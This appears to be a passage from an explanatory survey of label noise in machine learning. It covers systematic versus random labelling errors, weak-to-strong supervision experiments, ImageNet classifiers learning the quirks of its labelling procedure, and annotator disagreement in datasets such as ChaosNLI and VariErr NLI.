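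Maennel and colleagues traced part of this head start to the network's first layer, which responds to small patches of an image. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on random labels aligns the main directions of variation in this layer's weights with those in the image data, and they observed this alignment in practice. The network had learned from the images alone which patterns are common in photographs. With other starting weights and a different number of random classes, the later layers became so specialised in the meaningless labels that subsequent training was slower. In their two main examples, one with faster and one with slower training, final accuracy on the real labels was lower than without the random-label stage.

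Wrong labels can teach a network much more if they are systematic. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, so that it was right about 63% of the time. He used it to relabel all 50,000 training images and discarded every image it labelled correctly, leaving 18,768 images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set, about five times the rate of guessing.

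Random errors could not have had this effect. If each image had received one of its nine wrong labels at random, the lowest-loss prediction would have given the right class a probability of zero. The first network's errors instead followed from what it had learned. In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues suggest that such a network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which is often correct for real frogs.

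In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to read MNIST digits and then had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. In both experiments, the second network learned the behaviour of its labeller, another network, from labels that no person would have accepted as correct.

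### Errors that people make

Human errors are rarely random, because annotators misread the same definitions and confuse the same lookalikes. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) compares such errors with artificial noise, using tweets in which experts had marked the part of speech of every word. Crowd workers had later labelled the same words and agreed with the experts about 80% of the time.

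The researchers built several versions of the dataset with up to 17.5% wrong labels. In two versions, they introduced errors artificially, either uniformly or at rates that depended on the correct class. In the others, they replaced expert labels with conflicting answers from workers. For one of these, they used all of one worker's conflicting answers before moving on to the next worker, which preserved each worker's habits. They then trained a language model on each version and tested it against both the expert labels and labels with the same kind of errors as the training data.

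The model's error against the expert labels stayed low with artificial noise, even when 17.5% of the training labels were wrong, but rose with human errors. Its error against the flawed test labels fell in that case, because the model had learned to make the annotators' mistakes. In the most realistic versions, a researcher with only the flawed test set would have concluded that the model was more accurate than it was. The human errors were also harder to find afterwards, because many of them had about the same loss as correct labels, whereas artificial errors had a high loss.

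More recently, Khan and Misri (2026) compared random and concentrated errors at the same rate in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a model of about 395 million parameters on 2,818 examples to choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message, and tested it on 1,065 other examples with clean labels. In one condition, they replaced each label they corrupted with the wrong option that models trained on clean data rated most likely. For instance, they relabelled questions about logging in as questions about passwords.

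| Errors in the training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% |
| 20%, always the most confusable option | 79.4% |

At the same 20% rate, the concentrated errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the random ones did. But the right label was still four times as common as the wrong one, so with unlimited data neither kind of noise should have changed the model's top answers.

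Much of the gap is probably due to the small number of similar messages in each group. If 20% of labels are wrong, about 6% of groups of five similar messages will have at least three wrong labels. The right label may still be the most common in such a group if the errors are random, because they will usually be spread across different options. Concentrated errors all give the same wrong label, so it outnumbers the right one. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies, which Khan and Misri trained on the same labels, lost 19.5 points with 40% random errors and 35.1 points with 40% concentrated ones.

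The random errors also lowered the model's confidence relative to its accuracy, much as the derivation predicts. When the model was trained on clean labels, its confidence was on average 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 40% random errors, it was 24.3 points below, although part of this shift may come from a later adjustment step that used some of the same faulty labels.

The exact size of the gap between the two kinds of error is uncertain because Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition once, used messages written entirely by a language model, and identified the confusable options partly from the test examples, which could exaggerate the harm. They also didn't test errors concentrated on an arbitrary option, so they couldn't separate the effect of concentration from that of similarity.

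### Learning from a weaker model

A model can also be the annotator, which lets researchers control how good the labels are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a weak model supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained the weak model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained the strong model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels.

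One of Burns and colleagues' smaller experiments used ImageNet. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for images, with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a classifier built on a newer network that had learned from photographs without labels. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or 41.5%. They call this share the performance gap recovered.

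In the main experiments, a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or drawing inferences from a sentence. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

These gains seem to conflict with the derivation, in which the lowest-loss student copies its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited data the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. Their students trained briefly on limited data and already understood the tasks well from earlier training. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best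 moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

Whether the student copied an error depended on how easily it could predict the error. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that answered science questions using features from a language model. The student could use all of the features and the supervisor only some, so the student could reproduce any of the supervisor's answers.

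| Errors in the supervisor's labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Those of a classifier with fewer features | Little better than the supervisor |
| Random errors at the same rate | Much better than the labels |
| Those of a classifier with fewer features, plus random errors | About as good as that classifier before the random errors |

In the third case, the student filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

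They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that said whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the label, raised recovery to only 4.6%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

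Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for human supervisors. Their students had not learned from text written by weak models, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of text written by people and may find human errors much easier to predict. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) likewise argues that when language models or hurried people supervise complex writing tasks, their errors tend to be systematic, and that standard remedies for random noise may not help.

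Theorists have since tried to state when a student improves on its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises and extends one line of work, which relates the gain to the "misfit", or how much the trained student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, apart from a remainder term. A student that fits the labels perfectly has no misfit, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. The usual versions of this result assume that the student can represent the correct answers.

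In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyze a simplified case in which the student is a linear model and inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. The supervisors' accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether the student will do better or worse than they do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a related pattern in language models, where the similarity between supervisor and student can be used before training to predict how much the student will gain. It also reports that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models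 become more capable.

More labels from the same supervisor do not necessarily help. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the supervisor and student are the same kind of linear model, and adding more of the supervisor's labels can remove the student's advantage. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) found that, under their assumptions, some error remains whether the strong model is trained directly on weak labels or is first used to improve them, and neither method can remove it.

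Li and Cai also show that no one can tell from unlabelled data alone whether a student will improve on its supervisor. They describe two situations that have the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, and differ only in the correct answers. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 3 points lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 point higher in the other. Someone who has only the inputs and the supervisors' labels cannot tell which situation applies, however many examples they have. They would also need some labels from a source that does not share the supervisors' errors.

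## What do image classifiers learn from overlapping classes?

A photograph of a computer on a desk can belong at once to the ImageNet classes "desktop computer", "monitor", "computer keyboard" and "desk", but its original label names only one of them. Even a classifier that recognised all four objects would have to guess which one the label names, unless something in the picture indicated it. ImageNet classifiers predict the original label much more often than they would by guessing, so they must have learned something about the labelling procedure as well as about objects.

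### The random-choice ceiling

Beyer and colleagues measured this by comparing real classifiers with an imaginary "unbiased oracle", which picks at random from the labels that their ReaL annotations list as valid for an image. They calculated the oracle's expected accuracy for each class, using only images whose original label was among the valid ones. On these images, the oracle matches the original label every time if there is one valid label and half the time if there are two.

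They then selected the classes in which the choice between valid labels matters, keeping those for which the oracle scored below 90% and dropping fine-grained animal classes, where crowd workers' mistakes could have created false second labels. Of the 253 remaining classes, some mean nearly the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and others often appear together, such as "hammer" and "nail". The table shows five of these classes. VGG16 dates from 2014, and the other two networks are newer and more accurate.

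| Class | Random choice among valid labels | VGG16 | Assemble-ResNet152 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 88.6% | 93.2% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Random choice does so badly on desktop computers because 87% of these images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard.

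A classifier can beat the oracle on a single class without having learned anything about the labelling procedure. If it always chose "desktop computer" over "monitor", it would do well on desktop computers and badly on monitors. VGG16 may have favoured some labels in this way, since it scored twice as high as the oracle on desktop computers but lower than the oracle on three of the other classes in the table.

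The comparison across all 253 classes is stronger evidence. Beyer and colleagues plotted each classifier's class accuracies in sorted order. The curves of Noisy Student and another leading model, BiT-L, lay above the oracle's, so their average accuracy was higher. If ImageNet's procedure had picked at random among the valid labels, no classifier could have exceeded the oracle's average except by losing accuracy on classes outside the 253.

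The result does not show what the classifiers learned. People who search for "desktop computer" mostly want pictures of computers, so the search engines may have favoured photographs in which the computer was the main subject. A classifier that always named the most prominent object would then beat the oracle without using any cue a person would consider irrelevant.

### The spiked helmet and the uniform

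Tsipras and colleagues could test this explanation because they had asked crowd workers to name the main object in each image. On the 650 images for which most workers' choice differed from ImageNet's label, a classifier that named the most prominent object would usually miss the original label. Actual classifiers predicted that label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

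For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "military uniform" and "pickelhaube", a spiked German military helmet, but men wearing the helmet are often in uniform. People tend to name the uniform as the main object in these images, while classifiers predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this is because uniforms are common in images labeled "pickelhaube", but the helmets are rare in images labeled "military uniform".

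Suppose that 800 training images labelled "pickelhaube" also show a uniform, and only 10 labelled "military uniform" also show the helmet. When both objects are visible, the label is "pickelhaube" in 800 of 810 cases, so the classifier minimises its loss by giving that label a probability of about 99%. It still has to recognise the helmet, so its concept of a pickelhaube may be good. But it has also learned to name the helmet rather than the uniform, a rule that comes from what the image searches returned and would fail on photographs labelled by main subject.

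Tsipras and colleagues also examined pairs of classes that workers could not tell apart, accepting both names for images of either class. Classifiers did well on some of these pairs. On others, even the best classifiers were right less than 40% of the time, and none did much better than chance at choosing between the two names. Newer models had made little progress on these pairs. Some of the confusion probably began in the original labeling, when workers had to judge classes as similar as "rifle" and "assault rifle" and saw overlapping Wikipedia links for "laptop" and "notebook".

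The helmet and the confusable pairs probably have the same explanation. If the searches for two class names returned different kinds of pictures, a classifier can use that difference to predict the label, even when people consider both names correct, but it has nothing to learn from if the searches returned the same mixture and the workers did not sort it. Tsipras and colleagues inferred this from the models' accuracy, without comparing the search results. A classifier may also be accurate on a pair that confuses crowd workers because it learned a real difference between two species that non-experts cannot see.

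A weak cue seems to distinguish laptops from notebooks in ImageNet. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of both classes. Among the images it assigned to either class, its prediction matched the label for 45% of the "laptop" images and 79% of the "notebook" images. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenCLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels, so the two sets of photographs apparently differ a little in a way that matches how people use the words.

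### Models that did not learn from ImageNet's labels

If supervised classifiers have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, correcting the labels should raise their scores less than those of models trained in other ways. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on ImageNet's original labels and their new ReImageNet labels. The table shows seven of them. The first three are multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. The fourth, SigLIP 2, matches images with text, and the last three are supervised classifiers.

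| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change in points | Original label is the only valid one | Another label is the only valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 | 77.2% | 45.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 | 93.8% | 36.7% |
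| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 | 96.9% | 35.6% |

The last two columns show accuracy on the new labels for images with exactly one valid label. EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points when that label matches the original ImageNet label, but trails it by more than 10 points on the 2,763 images whose original label was wrong.

An incorrect prediction on those 2,763 images could be the original wrong label or a different wrong label. Results that Kisel and colleagues published earlier in 2026 can be used to distinguish these cases for 625 of the classes. They report how often each model was right under the original labels and under both sets of labels. For EVA-02, the figures are 90.13% and 84.37%. The difference is 5.76% of 31,250 images, so EVA-02 gave an original label that the annotators had rejected on 1,800 images. That is 61% of the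 2,972 images whose original label the annotators had replaced. The next table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Uses ImageNet's training labels | Gave the rejected original label | Gave a valid new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Yes | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Yes | 58% | 29% |
| DINOv3, compared with labelled images | Yes | 54% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Not directly | 48% | 34% |
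| DINOv3, compared with class names | Not directly | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Not directly | 38% | 38% |

None of the classifiers had trained on these validation images, so those that repeated the wrong labels must have learned a pattern from the training set or judged the label from the picture alone. GPT-4o gave the rejected labels 38% of the time, which shows that many of them look plausible without special training. The supervised classifiers gave them considerably more often.

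The two DINOv3 rows come closest to a controlled comparison. DINOv3 learns to represent images without using labels. One version then classifies an image using the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images, while the other compares the image with the class names. The version that used training labels was more accurate on ImageNet's original labels (84.2% versus 81.0%), but less accurate on images with one valid label that was not the original (27.1% versus 36.0%). It was also a much larger network, so the labels were not the only difference, although we would normally expect a larger network to do better.

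### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the 5-to-6-point gain for multimodal language models comes from more lenient scoring. With the new labels, any valid answer counts as correct for an image with several objects, which mainly helps models that had not learned which object the original ImageNet label would refer to. More lenient scoring cannot explain the results for images with only one valid label.

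Volkov and colleagues also tested models on 38,628 cropped images that each contained exactly one labelled object. SigLIP 2 scored 78.9% on these crops and EVA-02 77.8%, although EVA-02 was ahead on whole images. This fits the idea that EVA-02's lead depends partly on having learned how ImageNet labels whole scenes. But Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised classifiers may be less suited to close crops because they train on whole images.

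Mistakes in the new labels are a more serious problem. If an annotator wrongly rejected a correct label, a supervised classifier that gave that label would be marked wrong. Such mistakes will be disproportionately common among images whose original label was rejected. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test with the original label, the new label and two random alternatives. On images with a single new label that differed from the original, it chose the new label only 52% of the time. The test included just 36 such images, but the result suggests that many of the original labels were at least defensible.

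The annotators also saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which could have favoured models with similar training. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because SigLIP 2, which learned from images and text much as OpenCLIP did, gained less than the multimodal language models. GPT-4o's suggestions could not have affected the second table, because annotators saw them only in a later round.

The models also differ in size, training data and how researchers obtain their answers. GPT-4o scored 70.9% on the original labels when it named the object freely and 76.4% when it chose from a list of all the classes, a difference as large as the gain from correcting the labels. The comparison between model families is good evidence that supervised classifiers learned some of ImageNet's errors, but because of these other differences, the 10-point gap does not measure how many errors they learned.

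### Renaming the canoe

OpenCLIP relies on class names, so a researcher can change a name without changing the model or the images. Kisel and colleagues (2024) used this to test whether class names described the validation images, starting from a list of names that OpenAI had already improved.

| Earlier name | New name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canoe | Kayak | 48% | 100% |
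| Vespa | Motor scooter | 42% | 82% |
| Coffeemaker | Coffeepot | 48% | 84% |
| Sailboat | Yawl (boat) | 76% | 100% |

The result for "canoe" arose because all fifty validation images in the class show kayaks. OpenCLIP could already recognise kayaks, but about half of its answers counted as wrong because the class had the wrong name.

The other rows are harder to interpret because Kisel and colleagues found the new names by trial and error on the same images they used to measure accuracy. A broader name can also raise the accuracy of its own class by attracting images from other classes. By contrast, after "coffeemaker" became "coffeepot", accuracy on the neighbouring class "espresso machine" rose from 50% to 72% although its name had not changed, presumably because fewer espresso machines now matched "coffeepot".

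A supervised classifier doesn't use class names, so it learns whatever the training images in each class have in common. The "canoe" training images show mainly canoes, but also many kayaks and other boats. A classifier trained on them has probably learned a category closer to "small paddled boat" than to "canoe" or "kayak". It can score well on the kayaks labeled "canoe" in the validation set, so its accuracy would not show that the class name is wrong.

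### Do more accurate models learn more of the errors?

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on 1,428 ImageNet images for which most crowd workers had preferred a proposed new label to the original. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last place to first.

A prediction can't match both the wrong label and the right one, so a model that matches more of the wrong labels will tend to match fewer of the right ones. The ranking on the original labels is more informative. The most accurate models reproduced the wrong labels most often on images they had never trained on, which is possible only if the errors follow a pattern.

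These images made up only 2.9% of the validation images used in the comparison, and correcting their labels left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50, a larger version of the same design, if the share rose to about 9%.

The image selection probably exaggerated the reversal. The researchers' algorithm used a ResNet-50 to flag suspicious labels and propose alternatives, so the 1,428 images are ones where ResNet-50's label differed from ImageNet's and most workers chose ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's rise from 20th to second place is therefore unsurprising, and ResNet-18 may have benefited from having the same basic design. The researchers found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, where the small network VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19, but they had used a VGG network to flag those images.

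ReImageNet, whose annotators looked at every image, shows no such large reversal. The three supervised classifiers in the table above differ by 4.3 points on the original labels and by about one point on images whose single valid label is not the original. The most accurate of them, EVA-02, does slightly worse on those images. All three are large, so these results don't show how a network as small as ResNet-18 would compare.

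Northcutt and colleagues did not determine the cause. Larger networks may fit systematic errors more closely. Researchers may also have chosen designs and settings that happened to score well on the flawed validation labels. A third possibility is that larger networks are more sensitive to the difference between the training labels and the corrected test labels.

### Evidence that classifiers learn more than labelling habits

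Classifiers trained on one label per image learn a good deal about the other objects in it. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on images with several objects than on images with one. When they accepted the label of any object in the image, the difference almost disappeared, because many of the apparent errors correctly named another object.

Beyer and colleagues also checked models' second and third guesses against the ReaL labels. These were less accurate than the first guesses but far better than chance, and models with more accurate first guesses also had more accurate second guesses. The training loss should produce this pattern when similar pictures of desks carry different labels.

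Two of the models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, agreed with the ReaL labels on 90.6% and 90.5% of the images that had them, compared with 90.0% for ImageNet's original labels. A model trained on flawed labels can therefore become more accurate than those labels, as the experiments with random noise would suggest. But improvements on the original labels had become a poorer guide to real progress. Each additional point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

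*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested whether progress on ImageNet depended on its particular classes. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset of the same size with 1,000 deliberately arbitrary classes not in ImageNet. They chose the images by comparing web captions with WordNet definitions, and no person checked the labels. They then trained network designs from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022) from scratch on the new dataset, with the same limited tuning for each.

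The best network reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The two sets of accuracies were almost linearly related, with an adjusted R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The designs that researchers developed on ImageNet are evidently better at learning image categories in general.

This doesn't show that the networks learned the intended concepts. Salaudeen and Hardt tested each network on labels from the same procedure that had produced its training labels, so a network that was better at learning the procedure's systematic errors would also have scored higher. They also chose unrelated classes, which left few overlaps to exploit. They conclude that measuring progress may not require clean labels as long as the noise is unbiased, but ImageNet's mislabelling of pet ferrets is biased.

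### Training with several labels per image

If classifiers learn some things because they have to choose one label, changing the training target should change what they learn. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each class, so that the scores for "laptop", "notebook" and the other classes no longer had to add up to 100%. They also had BiT-L, an image classifier, predict a label for each training image after learning from other images, and removed the roughly 10% of images for which its prediction differed from the original label.

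With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 82.5% on ReaL after 90 passes through the data but 81.6% after 900, apparently because it had begun to fit the faulty labels. With both changes, it scored 83.1% after 90 passes and 84.1% after 900. This cleaning can miss systematic errors, as can other checks that rely on a model's agreement with the labels.

Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, automatically gave every training image a new set of labels. They first used a network trained without labels to divide each image into regions likely to contain objects. They then selected the regions that matched the image's original label, using an existing map of label predictions, and trained a small classifier on only those regions. This made the classifier less likely to label background as the main object. They applied the classifier to every region and combined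 its predictions, always keeping the original label. At a confidence threshold of 50%, about 20.5% of the training images received two or more labels.

The experiment compared five networks trained on the new labels with networks trained on single labels. Each cell shows the score with single labels, then with several labels.

| Network | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on ReaL | Score on COCO |
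|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 78.7 | 84.1 → 85.6 | 77.0 → 78.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3 → 80.2 | 84.7 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.2 |
| ViT-small | 81.4 → 82.0 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 79.1 → 83.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7 → 83.4 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 83.0 → 84.7 |
| ViT-large | 84.6 → 84.3 | 88.6 → 89.3 | 84.8 → 86.4 |

COCO is a separate collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. Its score, mean average precision, measures how well a network ranks images that contain an object above images that do not. The researchers trained each network further on COCO before testing it, so the gains show that the new ImageNet labels produced more useful features. Both sets of networks learned with separate yes-or-no scores, so the improvement did not come from dropping softmax.

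The two largest networks became slightly worse at predicting the original labels while improving on ReaL. One would expect this if single-label training had taught them which valid label ImageNet uses. But the drop is only 0.3 points, and Chen and colleagues suggest that larger networks may need longer training or different settings to benefit fully from the new labels.

The gains were largest on images with several objects. For ResNet-50, mean average precision on ReaL rose from 90.6 to 91.3 on images with one valid label, and from 71.1 to 74.3 on those with two.

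The automatic labels also contain errors. The supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* reports that a reviewer checked 50 validation images for which the method had added labels to those in ReaL, and found 74% of the additions correct. Most of the wrong additions were for objects outside the 1,000 classes, such as other stuffed toys labelled "teddy bear". The method also keeps every original label, including the wrong ones.

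It gives each region only one label, so it does not handle duplicate classes well. A lone portable computer is labeled either "laptop" or "notebook", even though the ReaL annotators gave both labels to 135 images, nearly nine-tenths of those in either class. The researchers tried adding the second label whenever two classes often shared images in ReaL, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ReaL by another 0.2 to 0.3 points. They left these results out of their main results because the correction used the same annotations as the test.

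## Why do annotators disagree, and when is it not error?

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, whether the workers who voted on it were unanimous or split. Other datasets keep every vote, and in these, attentive people often label the same example differently. Some of these disagreements come from mistakes, but many arise because the question has more than one reasonable answer.

### Five causes of disagreement

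Annotators can disagree because the input is unclear. A photograph may be too blurred to tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, even though only one of them was in front of the camera. Text can also be ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", whose grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.

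A category can be vague even when the input is clear. Two people who know a dog's exact height and weight can disagree about whether it is "large", because the word has no precise boundary.

Instructions can be incomplete. Until the ReImageNet team settled how to treat reflections, for instance, two careful annotators could label the same picture differently.

Annotators also disagree because their values and backgrounds differ. In an example from Chew and colleagues, one annotator always considers the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, so each applies a consistent standard.

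Finally, people make mistakes. A tired annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" as false despite knowing it is true. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently reject the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures. Giving the same answer twice therefore doesn't show that the answer is legitimate.

When an annotator makes a mistake because they are tired, collecting more votes will usually correct it. When annotators disagree because a term like "large" is vague, more votes won't make it more precise, so it needs a definition, such as a weight limit. When they disagree because their values differ, someone has to decide whose judgement the labels should record.

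### Datasets that keep every vote

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured disagreement about pictures in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, or about 51 per image. The 2,571 participants chose among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as "cat", "deer" and "truck", with no time limit. They saw an obvious image every 20 images, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who got too many of these wrong.

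The images in CIFAR-10H are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people disagree. The ten classes hardly overlap, so most of the disagreement presumably comes from unclear images.

The best-known dataset of disagreement about text uses natural language inference. In this task, annotators read a context and a statement, and decide whether the context makes the statement definitely correct ("entailment"), definitely incorrect ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the contexts are photo captions. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) explains that people read each caption and wrote one statement that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A later collection, MNLI, uses a wider range of speech and writing. For the test pairs, five people each chose a label, and the majority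 label became the official answer.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and MNLI. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers a related task about choosing between explanations. They picked pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI overstates how often people disagree about NLI pairs in general.

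One SNLI caption describes a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". Given this caption, 50 annotators called the statement "The person is falling to safety with the parachute" definitely correct, and 50 chose "neither". A reader who pictures a skydiver coming in to land will probably accept the statement, while one who pictures a paraglider enjoying the view will not.

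More votes can also change the majority label. Another caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators considered it definitely correct that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets from which Nie and colleagues drew the pairs.

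### Does disagreement disappear with more annotators?

If the original five annotators had disagreed only because there were so few of them, or because some were careless, a hundred attentive people should mostly have agreed. To find attentive people, Nie and colleagues gave applicants an entry test of five easy pairs, which about 40% failed. They then mixed pairs with a known, nearly unanimous answer in with the real ones, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the known-answer pairs fell below 75%. The remaining annotators still disagreed on many pairs.

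The splits were also reproducible. Nie and colleagues had 100 new people label random samples of 200 pairs and compared the two groups' labels using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, compared with 0.38 and 0.30 for a guess that gave each label a third of the votes. Random clicking would push every pair towards the same even split, so it can't explain splits that differ from pair to pair and recur with new people.

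Nie and colleagues built on *Inherent disagreements in human textual inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), in which 50 people judged each of nearly 500 pairs. That study also found that the disagreements were reproducible. Its annotators gave graded answers instead of choosing among three labels, so the need to pick a single label cannot fully explain the disagreement.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate answers

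Reproducible disagreement can still include mistakes, because many people may misread a sentence in the same way. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators with training in linguistics labelled 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it.

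Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. The table shows how many labels remained under this test and under a second test based on the other annotators' judgements. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Labels counted | Distinct labels for the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement |
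|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those with an explanation its own writer still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those with an explanation at least two of the other three accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The writers themselves judged 129 of the 878 labels (15%) to be errors. After these errors were removed, many pairs still had two or more valid labels. Agreement is higher in the last row partly because removing labels that other people reject automatically makes the rest look more consistent.

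Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In one pair, the statement is that newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5, while according to the context an insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. One annotator chose "entailment", with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this. Another chose "contradiction" because the price in the context is 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator also withdrew the answer, but two of the other three accepted it. "Contradiction" is therefore an error by its own annotator's judgment but a legitimate answer by the judgment of most of the others.

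Neither test is conclusive. Annotators can fail to recognise their own mistakes, and they may abandon a defensible answer after reading three explanations for a different one. But both tests are better than assuming that an unpopular label is wrong. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. When they instead ranked the labels by how few of the other trained annotators' judgements supported them, they found 47 errors in the first 100. GPT-4, which was given the explanations, found 46.

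Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same annotations using two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of error of other pairs. Part of this difference arises because they used the annotations themselves to identify the ambiguous pairs. When an error meant an answer that the annotator later rejected, ambiguous pairs had about a third lower odds of error than other pairs. Annotators were thus no more likely to take back their answers on ambiguous pairs, as we would expect if most of those answers were careful readings of the sentence.

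### Judging a feature and judging a rule

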